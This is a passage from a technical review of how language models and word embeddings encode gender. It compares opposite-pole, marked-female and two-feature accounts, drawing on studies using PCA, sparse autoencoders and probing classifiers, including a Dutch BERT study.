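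There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Dawkins was comparing ways to reduce bias, and trained a new inference model for each set of vectors. Once *he* and *she* have almost the same vector, a new model has to learn one answer for both, and "yes" is a natural answer if the pronoun refers back to the person in the first sentence. Nouns such as *man* and *woman* did not show the effect. After the deletion, the average probability fell from 0.20 to 0.15 for male nouns and rose from 0.04 to 0.06 for female ones. An older method, which removes a single gender direction from neutral words and makes them equidistant from the members of each gendered pair, moved both pronouns towards the middle, to 0.67 for *he* and 0.43 for *she*, as we would expect if they were opposite poles.

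### A default in the representation or in the readout

A model with opposite poles can also answer *he* after its gender information is removed. Suppose the gender coordinates are +1 for *father*, 0 for *parent* and −1 for *mother*, and the output intercept is 0.5. The probability of *he* is then 82% for *father*, 62% for *parent* and 38% for *mother*. Deleting the whole gender axis makes it 62% for every word. Someone who saw only that *mother* now leads to *he* could mistake the model for one with a marked female category.

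The default here is in the readout, the step that turns the model's final state into a choice of word. The vector for *parent* is halfway between those for *father* and *mother*, and the preference for *he* arises only at the output. When the default is in the representation, *parent* has the same gender coordinate as *father*. Deleting the male signal still distinguishes the two cases. It lowers the share of *he* for *father* from 82% to 62% in this example, but would change nothing if female were the marked category. *He* remains the preferred pronoun in both cases, so an experiment has to record the probabilities and not only the preferred pronoun.

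Many language models have no explicit constant in their last layer, but their readout can still have a default. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) treat the difference between a model's scores for *she* and *he* as a linear function of its state. If the last step multiplies the state x by a matrix W, and n is the vector that subtracts the score for *he* from the score for *she*, the difference is n·Wx. This equals r·x, where r = Wᵀn, so the single vector r determines how the state affects the comparison. This function has no intercept, but any state is the average state over all texts plus a deviation. The product of r with the average state is the same in every sentence, so it acts as an intercept.

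The line between representation and readout therefore depends partly on which component we choose as the starting point. Comparing several outputs would help distinguish a male default in the representation, which should affect every output that depends on gender, from a default that belongs to the word *he*, perhaps because *he* is frequent, and need not extend to other words. *Husband* and *wife* are a good test because *wife* is more frequent in the corpus counts that Sprouse and colleagues report. A default from word frequency alone would favour *wife*, whereas one in the representation would favour *husband*.

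### Why sparse autoencoders may split one axis

Another approach is to list a model's features and count those for gender. A sparse autoencoder is a network designed to produce such a list. It rewrites each of the model's vectors as a constant plus a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers then read the texts in which each direction is active and name it, for example "female person".

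In standard autoencoder designs, strengths cannot be negative. Under opposite poles, *father* contains g and *mother* contains −g, but a dictionary entry g with a positive strength can only produce the first. The autoencoder therefore needs a second entry that points the other way. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) uses male and female as an example of this splitting. An analyst would find separate male and female features even if the model represented gender on a single axis.

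Zhu and colleagues' design keeps the feature strengths with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. They trained it on four models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-4B, and show a feature that is positive for *man* and negative for *woman* in otherwise identical sentences. This does not prove that the models represent the two as opposite poles, because a signed feature can also combine two features that the model treats as separate.

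*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such a case in a small artificial network whose true features were known. The network stored two features in almost exactly opposite directions. One entry in the autoencoder's dictionary matched both directions, with a similarity above 0.999 ignoring sign, but was active for only one of the features. A count of dictionary entries can therefore underestimate the number of features as well as overestimate it.

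Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested another signed design on two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The share of entries that the autoencoder clearly used with both signs ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the model, the layer component and the size of the dictionary. People who judged the entries without knowing which method had produced them seldom found a nameable opposition between the two sides. But changing the strength of one signed entry moved the model's output in both directions, which a pair of seemingly opposite entries from a standard autoencoder did not do. Interventions are therefore better evidence for an axis than whether people can name its two sides.

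The marked-female account predicts a single female feature only if the autoencoder's constant equals the value for male and neutral words. If the constant is −1, halfway between *father* at 0 and *mother* at −2, the autoencoder again needs one entry for each direction. Each autoencoder design relies on its own assumptions about how a model arranges concepts, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues in general terms, and those assumptions partly determine what the autoencoder finds.

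### Features and contrasts

Park and colleagues distinguish two kinds of two-valued concept. A binary feature is the presence or absence of one attribute, such as being an animal. A binary contrast is a choice between two attributes, such as mammal or bird, and one of their main examples is male and female. These resemble privative and equipollent oppositions, respectively.

They require that adding an attribute's vector to the model's state makes that attribute more likely without affecting unrelated or more specific choices. For example, adding the vector for "animal" must not make *dog* more likely relative to *cat*. They prove that if such a vector exists, all words with the attribute have the same projection on it and, with a suitable origin, all other words project to 0. They also prove that if two attributes both have such vectors, the vector for the contrast between them is the difference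 between their vectors.

If gender has both a female feature f and a male feature m, the contrast is f − m. On the marked-female account there is no m, so the contrast is just f. Opposite poles don't fit the definition of a feature. Neither *father* nor *parent* is female, so both should have the same projection on a vector for "female", but a single axis puts them at +1 and 0.

A researcher could test for this difference by pushing the model's state towards female. If male and female are opposite poles, the push makes *father* less likely relative to *parent*. If female is a marked category, or if male and female are two features at right angles, the push makes *mother* more likely but does not change the odds between *father* and *parent*.

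Park and colleagues tested their theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. In Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, words not used to estimate the vectors had projections close to 1 on the vectors for their own categories, after rescaling, while random words had projections close to 0. Adding the vector for the contrast between plant and animal raised animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on the logarithmic scale, but changed reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average. Language models can evidently store many categories as the presence or absence of one attribute, as the marked-female account requires. However, Park and colleagues set the origin at the average of the whole vocabulary, most of which has nothing to do with people, so a random word's projection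 of 0 on a female vector would not show where *parent* is.

They also prove that the vector for a specific category equals the vector for the general one plus a component at right angles to it, so "bird" is "animal" plus such a component. If "actor" covers everyone in the profession, "actress" would likewise be "actor" plus an extra component, which is the formula for female as the marked category.

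The evidence for these right angles is less clear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that they appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason for them. Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they shuffled the word vectors, the right angles remained if the words for each specific category were also among the words for the general one, but disappeared when the researchers sampled the two sets of words independently. With the real vectors, the right angles remained in both cases. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchical pattern is real but attributes it to how often words appear near each other, and finds that the pattern does not require exact right angles. Park and colleagues' method also works only for the final layer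 and, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, for concepts that correspond to single tokens.

### Predictions by account

The table assumes that m and f are at right angles and that, on the two-feature account, the output has no intercept favouring either pronoun. The second column shows opposite poles without an output intercept, and the third shows the same axis with an intercept that favours *he*.

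| Test | Opposite poles | Opposite poles, output favours *he* | Marked female | Two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for male against female words | Separates them | Separates them | Separates them | Separates them |
| PCA on centred pairs | One direction | One direction | One direction | One direction |
| Position of *parent* | Halfway between *father* and *mother* | Halfway between *father* and *mother* | Same as *father* | Off the line between them |
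| Pronoun for *parent* | Undecided | *He* | *He* | Undecided |
| *Mother* without the female signal | Undecided | *He*, less strongly than for *father* | *He*, as strongly as for *father* | Undecided |
| *Father* without the male signal | Undecided | *He*, less strongly than before | No change | Undecided |
| Odds of *father* against *parent* after a push towards female | Fall | Fall | No change | No change |
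| Standard sparse autoencoder | Two opposite features | Two opposite features | One female feature, or two if the constant is between the genders | Two features |

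## Measurements on pairs of gendered words

Most measurements since 2016 have used only gendered pairs such as *father* and *mother*. Such measurements can show how many directions the pairs share, but not where a word without gender, such as *parent*, lies relative to them. The few studies that also include words without gender come closer to showing which of the three accounts is correct.

### How many directions the pairs share

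Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced the PCA method that most later work uses. They studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on English Google News articles. Their ten pairs were *she*/*he*, *her*/*his*, *woman*/*man*, *Mary*/*John*, *herself*/*himself*, *daughter*/*son*, *mother*/*father*, *gal*/*guy*, *girl*/*boy* and *female*/*male*. They subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, scaled the ten differences to the same length and ran PCA on them. The first component explained most of the variance. With ten random vectors, the share of variance explained declines only gradually from one component to the next.

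The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some of the words have other senses. *Man* appears in the exclamation "oh man!", and *grandfather* is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Different pairs also carry different stereotypes, and word counts in any finite set of texts are partly random. Still, even a single pair identifies a word's gender fairly well. Crowd workers listed words that they considered male or female by definition, such as *menswear* and *waitress*. For the 100 most frequent suggestions, checking whether a word was closer to *she* or to *he* gave the right gender 92% of the time, compared with 75% for *Mary* and *John*.

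The words *male* and *female* both fell on the female side of the gender direction, with *female* further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that phrases like *male nurse* and *male escort* were the reason. Writers seldom need to specify that a man is male, so they may use the word mostly where readers would expect a woman. Centring the pair hides this asymmetry. The paper mentions that *actress* is the marked form of *actor*, but its method cannot show whether the vectors have the same structure. Finding one dominant component rules out the possibility that each pair differs in its own way, but is consistent with all three accounts.

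ELMo, a 2018 language model, gives a word a different vector in each sentence, unlike word2vec. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 English sentences with gendered words and made a copy of each with the genders swapped. For each pair, they subtracted one version's vector for the occupation word from the other's, then ran PCA on the differences. They found two main components. The first separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the second separated *lawyer* and *developer* from *cashier* and *nurse*. They call these contextual and occupational gender, and base this interpretation on a plot of a few sentence pairs such as "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake".

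Each of these components has male at one end and female at the other, so none of them is a male or female feature of the kind in the two-feature account. A male feature would separate sentences about men from all others, including those with no gender. Swapping *he* and *she* could not reveal such a feature. If the model adds m for *he* and f for *she*, every swap produces the same difference, m − f, which is a single direction. To obtain m and f, researchers would have to replace *he* with *they* and *she* with *they* separately.

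The second component must have another source. Each difference compares an occupation with itself, so any fixed association between *nurse* and women cancels out. An occupational component can appear only if the swap changes the vector for *nurse* differently from the vector for *lawyer*. The result therefore counts against a model in which a pronoun shifts every occupation by the same amount, but none of the three accounts requires such a model.

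A male default in ELMo could come from its training text, which contained 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. Even stereotypically female occupations appeared with male pronouns 81,000 times and with female pronouns 36,000 times. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on ELMo's vectors also recognised male contexts more accurately than female ones.

In 2025, An and colleagues applied the pair method to four newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They kept Bolukbasi's pairs except for *Mary* and *John*, and averaged each word's vector over 6,000 contexts from English Wikipedia, half of them made by swapping genders. The first component explained 32–42% of the variance. If the variance were evenly spread, each of the nine possible components would explain about 11%. One direction therefore dominates in these models too, although it leaves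 more than half of the variation between pairs unexplained.

Mistral was a partial exception, because its first component stood out less and the first two together seemed to capture gender better. The researchers' check with 470 first names helps to show what the second component contains. They gave the classifier either each name's whole vector or only its projection on one direction. The table gives the accuracy with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

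| Model | Whole vector | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

The first component was clearly worse than the whole vector only in Mistral. But Mistral's second component was only about three points better than a random direction, so it had little to do with the gender of names. It may reflect some other difference between the pairs, such as the informality of *gal* and *guy*. Separate male and female features would again combine into m − f, so the second component is not evidence for them, and the finding still fits all three accounts.

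### Grammar and meaning in Spanish and French

In Spanish, the difference between *abogado* and *abogada* ("lawyer") combines the sex of the person with the grammatical class of the noun. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, separated the two in fastText vectors trained on the Spanish and French Wikipedias. They found the grammatical direction using about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most of these nouns have no partner of the other gender to subtract, so they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. The analysis predicted the grammatical gender of new nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

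For the semantic direction, they ran PCA on pairs such as *mujer* ("woman") and *hombre* ("man"). It had a cosine similarity of 0.389 with the grammatical direction, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The overlap makes sense because *mujer* is feminine in both respects. Zhou and colleagues removed it by subtracting the part of the semantic direction that lay along the grammatical one. With both directions scaled to length 1, this means:

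semantic direction = PCA direction − 0.389 × grammatical direction

The result is perpendicular to the grammatical direction. The separation is imperfect because the nouns used to compute the grammatical direction include some for people, such as *mujer* itself.

Zhou and colleagues then plotted selected Spanish words along the grammatical and semantic directions. The masculine and feminine forms of occupations fell on opposite sides of zero on both. They were about equally far from zero on the grammatical direction, but the feminine forms were further out on the semantic one, where words for things, such as *map* and *spoon*, lay near zero.

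A separate test measured the imbalance. For each occupation word, the researchers calculated its average similarity to a set of male words minus its average similarity to a set of female words. They totaled these values separately for the masculine and feminine forms, then compared the sizes of the two totals. The totals differed by 3.69 for 58 Spanish occupations and by 2.34 for 23 French ones, or about 0.06 and 0.10 per occupation. Random regroupings of the words almost never produced such a large gap. However, the test uses the complete vectors, so grammatical gender contributes to the result. It also ignores signs, so only the plot shows that the feminine forms are further out.

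In the plot, *abogado* was on the male side of zero, but closer to zero than *abogada*. If words for things, such as *map* and *spoon*, mark the neutral point, this counts against the simplest version of two accounts. The two words would be equally far from zero if male and female were symmetric opposite poles, and *abogado* would be at zero if female were the marked category. One explanation is that a fixed vector averages over all uses of a word. *Abogados* can mean a mixed group or a group of men, so its uses may be partly neutral and partly male, while *abogadas* is always female. The vectors would then reflect the two readings that Jakobson described for unmarked nouns.

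English occupation nouns are a better stand-in for a person of unknown gender than a word for a spoon. Zhou and colleagues compared them with Spanish occupation nouns, using vectors that place both languages in the same space. *Lawyer* was closer to *abogado* than to *abogada*, while *nurse* was closer to the feminine *enfermera*. To remove such English stereotypes, they deleted the gender direction from the English vectors and aligned the languages again. In a plot of five occupations, the masculine forms were now closer to the English words than the feminine forms were.

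They also used the vectors to translate occupations by analogy. For example, *doctor* minus *good* plus *buena* (the feminine form of "good") should be close to *doctora*. The score was 1 if the correct word ranked first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. Masculine forms averaged 0.69 in Spanish and 0.65 in French, while feminine forms averaged only 0.21 and 0.17. When the researchers deleted the English gender direction and moved each Spanish pair so that its members were equally far from zero on the semantic direction, the Spanish scores became 0.64 and 0.35. More than half of the gap remained, so the words' positions along this one direction cannot fully explain it. Frequency may also matter, since *abogado* probably occurs more often than *abogada*, which would give it a more reliable vector.

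Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found another sign that a single direction does not capture gender. In Italian word2vec vectors, nouns for things had an average similarity of 0.442 if they shared a grammatical gender and 0.385 if they did not. The English translations of the same pairs showed almost no difference. Setting every noun's projection on a gender direction like Bolukbasi's to zero only shrank the Italian gap from 0.057 to 0.049. Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that this is because pairs like *he* and *she* mainly define the semantic gender direction, and most of the grammatical gender direction lies outside it.

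### Words for people

Of these studies, the one by Bailey and colleagues comes closest to a neutral-word test. It used fastText vectors trained on the May 2017 edition of Common Crawl, a collection of nearly 3 billion web pages. The words for people included *someone*, *humanity*, *they* and *citizenry*. The lists for men and women had words like *guy* and *lady* but left out kinship terms such as *aunt* as too narrow. This avoids the problem that *father* and *mother* may not follow the same pattern as other nouns.

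The words for people had an average cosine similarity of 0.16 with words for men and 0.14 with words for women, a gap of 0.017 before rounding. The effect was 0.465 standard deviations in fastText vectors and 0.67 in GloVe vectors. Words like *he* and *man*, which can refer to anyone, explain little of it. When Bailey and colleagues removed them and their female counterparts, the effect in fastText was still 0.43. Words for men were not significantly more frequent in the corpus than words for women. Vectors from biomedical texts gave similar results.

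How far towards male a gap of 0.017 places the words for people depends on how large the same gap is for the gendered words themselves. In the invented cases below, the first two columns give the average word's similarity to words for men minus its similarity to words for women. The last column shows where a gap of 0.017 would lie on a scale from −1 (the average word for women) to +1 (the average word for men).

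| Gap for words for men | Gap for words for women | Position of words for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | +0.67 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.33 |

In the first case, male and female are close to being opposite poles, and in the second, female is close to being a marked category. In the third, words for women resemble one another more than words for men do, which moves the midpoint and places the words for people further towards male. In the last, words for men resemble one another more, and the words for people would be on the female side. Researchers could calculate the real position from the same vectors by measuring how similar the words within each gendered list are to one another.

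*Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024) tested a related imbalance with about 4,000 first names. Women's names were more similar to words for women than men's names were to words for men. This supported the paper's second hypothesis, that women are more closely associated with the concept "woman" than men are with the concept "man". The result makes the third case more plausible than the fourth, although the words in Bailey and colleagues' lists are not names.

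The tests of stereotypes do not depend on finding a midpoint. In the first set of traits, words for women were closer to traits typical of women than to traits typical of men by 0.34 standard deviations, while the difference for words for men was only 0.06. The figures were 0.30 and 0.04 for the second set of traits, and 0.54 and 0.20 for verbs. Words for men were also closer to verbs typical of women, but this difference was not statistically significant. It was significant in the repetition with GloVe. Neither the opposite-poles account nor the marked-female account predicts a difference in this direction for words for men.

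These results count against any account in which male and female words differ from neutral words by equal amounts. This excludes the symmetric versions of both opposite poles and two features. In the two-feature version, *person* would be equally similar to both groups if m and f had the same length and were at right angles to the shared content. The results are compatible with versions in which the female component is larger than the male one. Zhou and colleagues' plot of Spanish words has the same pattern. A marked female category is the extreme case, in which the male component is zero, and neither study shows that it is zero.

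### Newer models

fastText and GloVe are much simpler than current language models, and there is less evidence of this kind for newer systems. In 2025 Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. They compared the most frequent English words with eight male and eight female words and counted how many were closer to the male ones.

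| Model | Top 100 words | Top 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 86% | 54% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 79% | 67% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 69% | 71% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 83% | 86% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 38% | 37% |

Four models lean male and OpenAI's leans female. Most of these words have nothing to do with people, so the lean is not the same as a male default. An offset across the whole vocabulary could produce it, for instance if the eight male words happened to be more similar to English words in general. The result does not rule out any of the three accounts, but it is a reason not to assume that a pattern in fastText holds in every newer model.

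Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, tested 12 models, ranging from fixed word vectors to frontier language models. They compared the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases with people's ratings of how concrete each one is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The most feminine tenth of these averaged 3.42, and the most masculine tenth averaged 2.83. The correlation between masculine association and concreteness was negative in all 12 models, averaging −0.174.

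The neutral words *humanity* and *citizenry* are more abstract than *guy* or *lady*, and might lean male for that reason rather than because they refer to people. This effect is probably too small to explain Bailey and colleagues' result, since the average correlation for single words was only −0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Still, a repeat of the test on current models should include neutral words such as *neighbour* and *passenger*, which are as concrete as the gendered ones.

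An and colleagues ran something close to a neutral-word test on their four language models. They gave the models sentences that state a named person's occupation and then repeat the name, and projected both occurrences of the name onto the gender direction. Jobs with many women, such as *nurse*, moved the name towards female, and jobs with many men, such as *comedian*, moved it towards male. The shifts were smaller for strongly gendered names, except in OLMo. As a baseline, the researchers used *person* in place of an occupation. On the marked-female account, *comedian* should move a name no further towards male than *person* does, while on the opposite-poles account it should move it further. The researchers describe the trend by comparing the two groups of jobs with each other, not with *person*, so their description doesn't show which account is right.

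## Classifiers that read gender from a model's vectors

Klein and colleagues studied their Dutch BERT model with classifiers instead of differences between paired words. They concluded that the model represents male as a diffuse, unmarked default and female as something more specific, which is close to the marked-female account. Their evidence is a gap in recall between the two genders, but such a gap can also arise when a classifier has slightly more male examples than female ones, as theirs did.

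### A model trained on Dutch books

Many Dutch job titles come in pairs like *actor* and *actress*. *Verpleger* ("nurse") was once a word for men and is now increasingly used for everyone, while *verpleegster*, with a feminine suffix, always means a woman. Speakers in the Netherlands tend to avoid the feminine forms, especially for prestigious jobs, and some of these forms sound belittling. Flemish speakers use them more freely.

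The researchers trained a 12-layer BERT from scratch on 508 books from SoNaR-500, a collection of written Dutch. The books contain about 26 million words, which is very little by current standards. Any gender pattern in the model had to come from these books rather than from the English text that dominates many other models' training data. The researchers could also save copies of the model during its 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to see when gender appeared. They chose not to correct the books' imbalance between men and women.

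For each saved copy, they collected final-layer vectors for 31 pairs of gendered words, such as *vader* and *moeder* ("father" and "mother"). They took at most 200 occurrences of each word to keep the two classes about equal in size. Many words reached this limit, but *barones* ("baroness") occurred only eight times and *baron* 136 times. The final set had 5,170 male and 4,798 female examples. More than two thirds of the pairs are kinship terms or titles, the two groups that Bobaljik and Zocca found to be exceptions to the marked and unmarked pattern. The set has no gender-neutral words, such as an equivalent of *parent*.

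The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a common kind of linear probe. Klein and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, and did this five times. They kept all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising that *moeder* is female. They took the classifier's weights as the model's gender direction. They also trained 768 further classifiers, each using only one dimension.

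### Gender across many dimensions

The full classifier started at chance, passed 68% accuracy by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% at around epoch 20. The best single dimension, number 211, reached more than 77% on its own by epoch 100, and four others also did fairly well alone. When the researchers used every dimension except 211, accuracy stayed above 92%. Klein and colleagues conclude that the model distributes gender over many dimensions and has no single "gender unit".

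That conclusion is correct about the 768 numbers in the vector, but it doesn't establish how many directions encode gender. Gender can look "distributed" across the numbers even when male and female are opposite ends of a single direction. Suppose that a model with four dimensions adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to male words and (−1, −1, −1, −1) to female words. Each dimension then indicates gender, and removing any one leaves three that still do, yet all the words lie along one line. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions, An and colleagues could classify first names almost as well with a single direction as with the full vector.

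The claim about markedness comes from comparing recall for male and female examples. For the model at epoch 50, the researchers calculated both recalls for each single-dimension classifier and grouped the dimensions into 30 clusters with similar recall. Male recall was high across many dimensions, while female recall varied much more, from below 0.1 in several dimensions to 0.74 in the best one.

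Klein and colleagues infer that information about the male class is spread widely over the vector, while information about the female class is concentrated in fewer dimensions. They interpret this to mean that male is the unmarked default and that male and female are not "opposite poles of a single semantic dimension".

### What a gap in recall can mean

The classifiers had only two labels, male and female, so a dimension that helps identify female words helps identify male words by exactly the same amount. Information about one class therefore cannot be spread over more dimensions than information about the other. A classifier's error rates for the two classes can differ, depending on where it places its boundary.

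Consider a dimension that has nothing to do with gender. The best weight for it is zero, so every example gets the same score, the intercept *b*. Training an SVM minimises a total penalty. In the standard version, a male example adds 1 − *b* to the total and a female example adds 1 + *b*, as long as *b* is between −1 and 1. With the Dutch word counts, the total is:

5,170 × (1 − *b*) + 4,798 × (1 + *b*) = 9,968 − 372*b*

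The total is lowest at *b* = 1, which makes every score positive. The classifier therefore labels everything "male", and its recall is 100% for male examples and 0% for female ones. A surplus of 372 examples, less than 4% of the set, is enough to cause this. The dimension contains no information about gender, but someone who read recall as a measure of information would conclude that it represents the male class perfectly.

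Dimensions that carry a little information about gender are affected too. The table below shows results calculated for hypothetical dimensions in which male and female are opposite poles. Male and female values follow bell curves of the same width, with averages some distance apart. The class sizes match the Dutch data, and the boundary is where it causes the fewest errors.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Male recall | Female recall | Accuracy |
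|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94% | 7% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 24% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 76% | 77% |

Male recall is fairly high in every row, while female recall ranges from below 0.1 to about 0.75. This resembles the Dutch result, but the calculation does not assume that female is a marked category. The last row has the same accuracy as dimension 211, and its female recall is close to 0.74, the highest that Klein and colleagues report, though their accuracy and recall figures come from different epochs.

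The real classifiers probably did not follow this pattern exactly. Because the researchers kept all occurrences of a word together, some of the five training sets may by chance have had more female examples than male ones, which would push weak classifiers the other way. The calculation shows only that opposite poles and a slight imbalance could produce the reported pattern.

A genuine female feature could also produce it. Suppose a dimension is active for 24% of female examples and no male ones, perhaps because it represents motherhood. The best rule then labels active cases "female" and everything else "male". The next table compares this dimension with the weak one from the second row above, and with a dimension that is active for 24% of male examples and no female ones.

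It adds two other measures, precision and a ranking score. Precision is the share of examples labelled "female" that are female. The ranking score is the share of all pairs of one male and one female example that the dimension puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. This score doesn't depend on a boundary, and 0.5 is chance.

| Invented dimension | Male recall | Female recall | Precision for "female" | Ranking score |
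|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with opposite poles | 79% | 24% | 51% | 0.53 |
| Active for some female examples | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0.62 |
| Active for some male examples | 24% | 100% | 55% | 0.62 |

Female recall is 24% in both of the first two rows, but precision and the ranking score differ. The label "female" is little better than a guess in the weak dimension and always right in the one with a female feature. Klein and colleagues report neither precision nor the ranking score, so their results don't show how many of the dimensions with low female recall contain a female feature and how many contain almost nothing.

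The last row is a problem for Klein and colleagues' interpretation. A feature that only some male words have produces low male recall and high female recall, so if the model had spread male features over many dimensions, male recall should be low in many of them. They found the opposite. Taken at face value, high male recall with low female recall suggests either an empty dimension or a feature that only some female words have. In the second case, the female features would be the widely spread ones. This could still fit the marked-female account, which requires female features but doesn't require them to be concentrated in a few dimensions.

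Precision and recall can also differ widely in real data. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports a classifier that inferred the sex of Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from their first names. It is not a language model, but the paper gives the full counts. The classifier labelled 2,310 women correctly and 1,129 as men, so its recall for women was 67%. It labelled only 57 of 2,804 men as women, so its precision for women was 98%. A "female" label was therefore good evidence that a taxpayer was a woman. A classifier that ignored the names and labelled two thirds of each sex "female" would have had about the same recall for women, but a precision of only 55%.

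Other studies correct for unequal classes by giving more weight to examples from the smaller one. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, and *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Schröter and Basirat, 2025) does something similar. With such weights, the total penalty for an uninformative dimension would be the same for every *b* between −1 and 1, so the classifier would have no reason to favour "male". Klein and colleagues describe the limit of 200 occurrences per word but do not mention weighting. It would be easy to repeat their analysis with equal classes and see how much of the gap remains.

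Deleting parts of a model is a more direct test than measuring recall. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) found that such deletions harmed feminine agreement in French much more than masculine agreement.

### Job nouns in sentences

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the subject of a sentence changes the gender of a job noun's vector. They built 5,148 short sentences such as *De vrouw is een directeur* ("The woman is a director"). The subjects were words like *man*, *vrouw* ("woman") and *tante* ("aunt"), and the jobs were 46 nouns that also have a feminine form. They based each job's stereotype on official Dutch statistics for 2024. Women were the majority in 27 jobs, from pharmacy assistant (93% women) to librarian (63%), and men in the other 19, from artist (41% women) to metalworker (3%).

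For each sentence, the researchers took the final-layer vector of the job noun and projected it onto the gender direction from the main classifier. They counted the result as correct if it fell on the side of the subject's gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when the subject's gender matched the job's stereotype and 43.7% when it did not.

With a male subject, accuracy fell from 93% for stereotypically male jobs to 40% for stereotypically female ones. With a female subject, it fell from 78% for stereotypically female jobs to 46% for stereotypically male ones. Klein and colleagues take the larger fall for male subjects, 53 points against 32, as a sign that a mismatch affects the model more when the subject is male. But the figures for women include nouns with feminine suffixes, which can't be used with a male subject (*de man is een verpleegster* would be ungrammatical). For nouns without a suffix,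 accuracy with female subjects fell from 60% to 9%, a drop of 51 points, which is almost the same as for men.

The results are easier to interpret as the share of sentences in which the job noun fell on the female side. For example, an accuracy of 40% with male subjects means that 60% of the nouns fell on the female side.

| Job noun | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female job, no suffix (*verpleger*) | 60% | 60% |
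| Stereotypically male job, no suffix (*directeur*) | 7% | 9% |
| Stereotypically female job, feminine suffix (*verpleegster*) | – | 97% |
| Stereotypically male job, feminine suffix (*directrice*) | – | 83% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made no difference for stereotypically female jobs and a two-point difference for stereotypically male ones, while changing the type of job made a difference of more than 50 points. The noun's position along this direction therefore depended on the job and the suffix, and hardly on the person in the sentence.

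Klein and colleagues describe the nouns without suffixes as defaulting to male. That description fits the nouns for stereotypically male jobs, but a stereotype would produce the same result. It doesn't fit the nouns for stereotypically female jobs, most of which fell on the female side even when the sentence was about a man. If the model treated every noun without a feminine mark as male, all of these nouns would have fallen on the male side. Stereotypes explain the main pattern at least as well as a general male default does.

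The results still lean somewhat towards male. Women hold on average about 75% of the stereotypically female jobs and 25% of the stereotypically male ones, so the two groups are equally far from an even split. Yet 92% of the results for male jobs were on the male side, while only 60% of those for female jobs were on the female side. This may be because Dutch books often call a female nurse *verpleegster*, which leaves *verpleger* for men and for general statements. The noun would then be more closely associated with men in the books than the job is in the employment statistics. Jakobson's inference from the unused feminine form would also make the noun seem more male to human readers.

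The lean could also come from the choice of zero as the dividing line. The paper's formula, as written, uses only the sign of the projection and omits the classifier's intercept, so zero may not be the line that separated male from female words in training. Even the training line might not suit job nouns, which differ from *vader* and *moeder* in many other ways. If the positions of both groups of jobs follow bell curves of equal width, moving the line by about 0.6 standard deviations would change the female shares from 60% and 8% to 80% and 20%, which are symmetrical. Moving it would not remove the effect of stereotype or create an effect of the subject.

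Neutral words would also help here. Dutch has a few job titles with no male history, such as *leerkracht* ("teacher"), and *persoon* ("person") could serve as the subject. Klein and colleagues left such job titles out of their study. Comparing the position of *De persoon is een leerkracht* with the positions of sentences about men and women would come much closer to testing the three accounts than the existing sentences do.

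The suffix had the largest effect on stereotypically male jobs, raising the female share from 9% to 83%. All three accounts predict an effect, since under each a feminine word should be further towards female than its general counterpart. The researchers do not attribute the effect to the suffix alone, because the gender direction mixes word forms with social associations. They suggest testing invented job titles, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which differ in their endings but have no stereotype.

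### Did the model ignore the subject?

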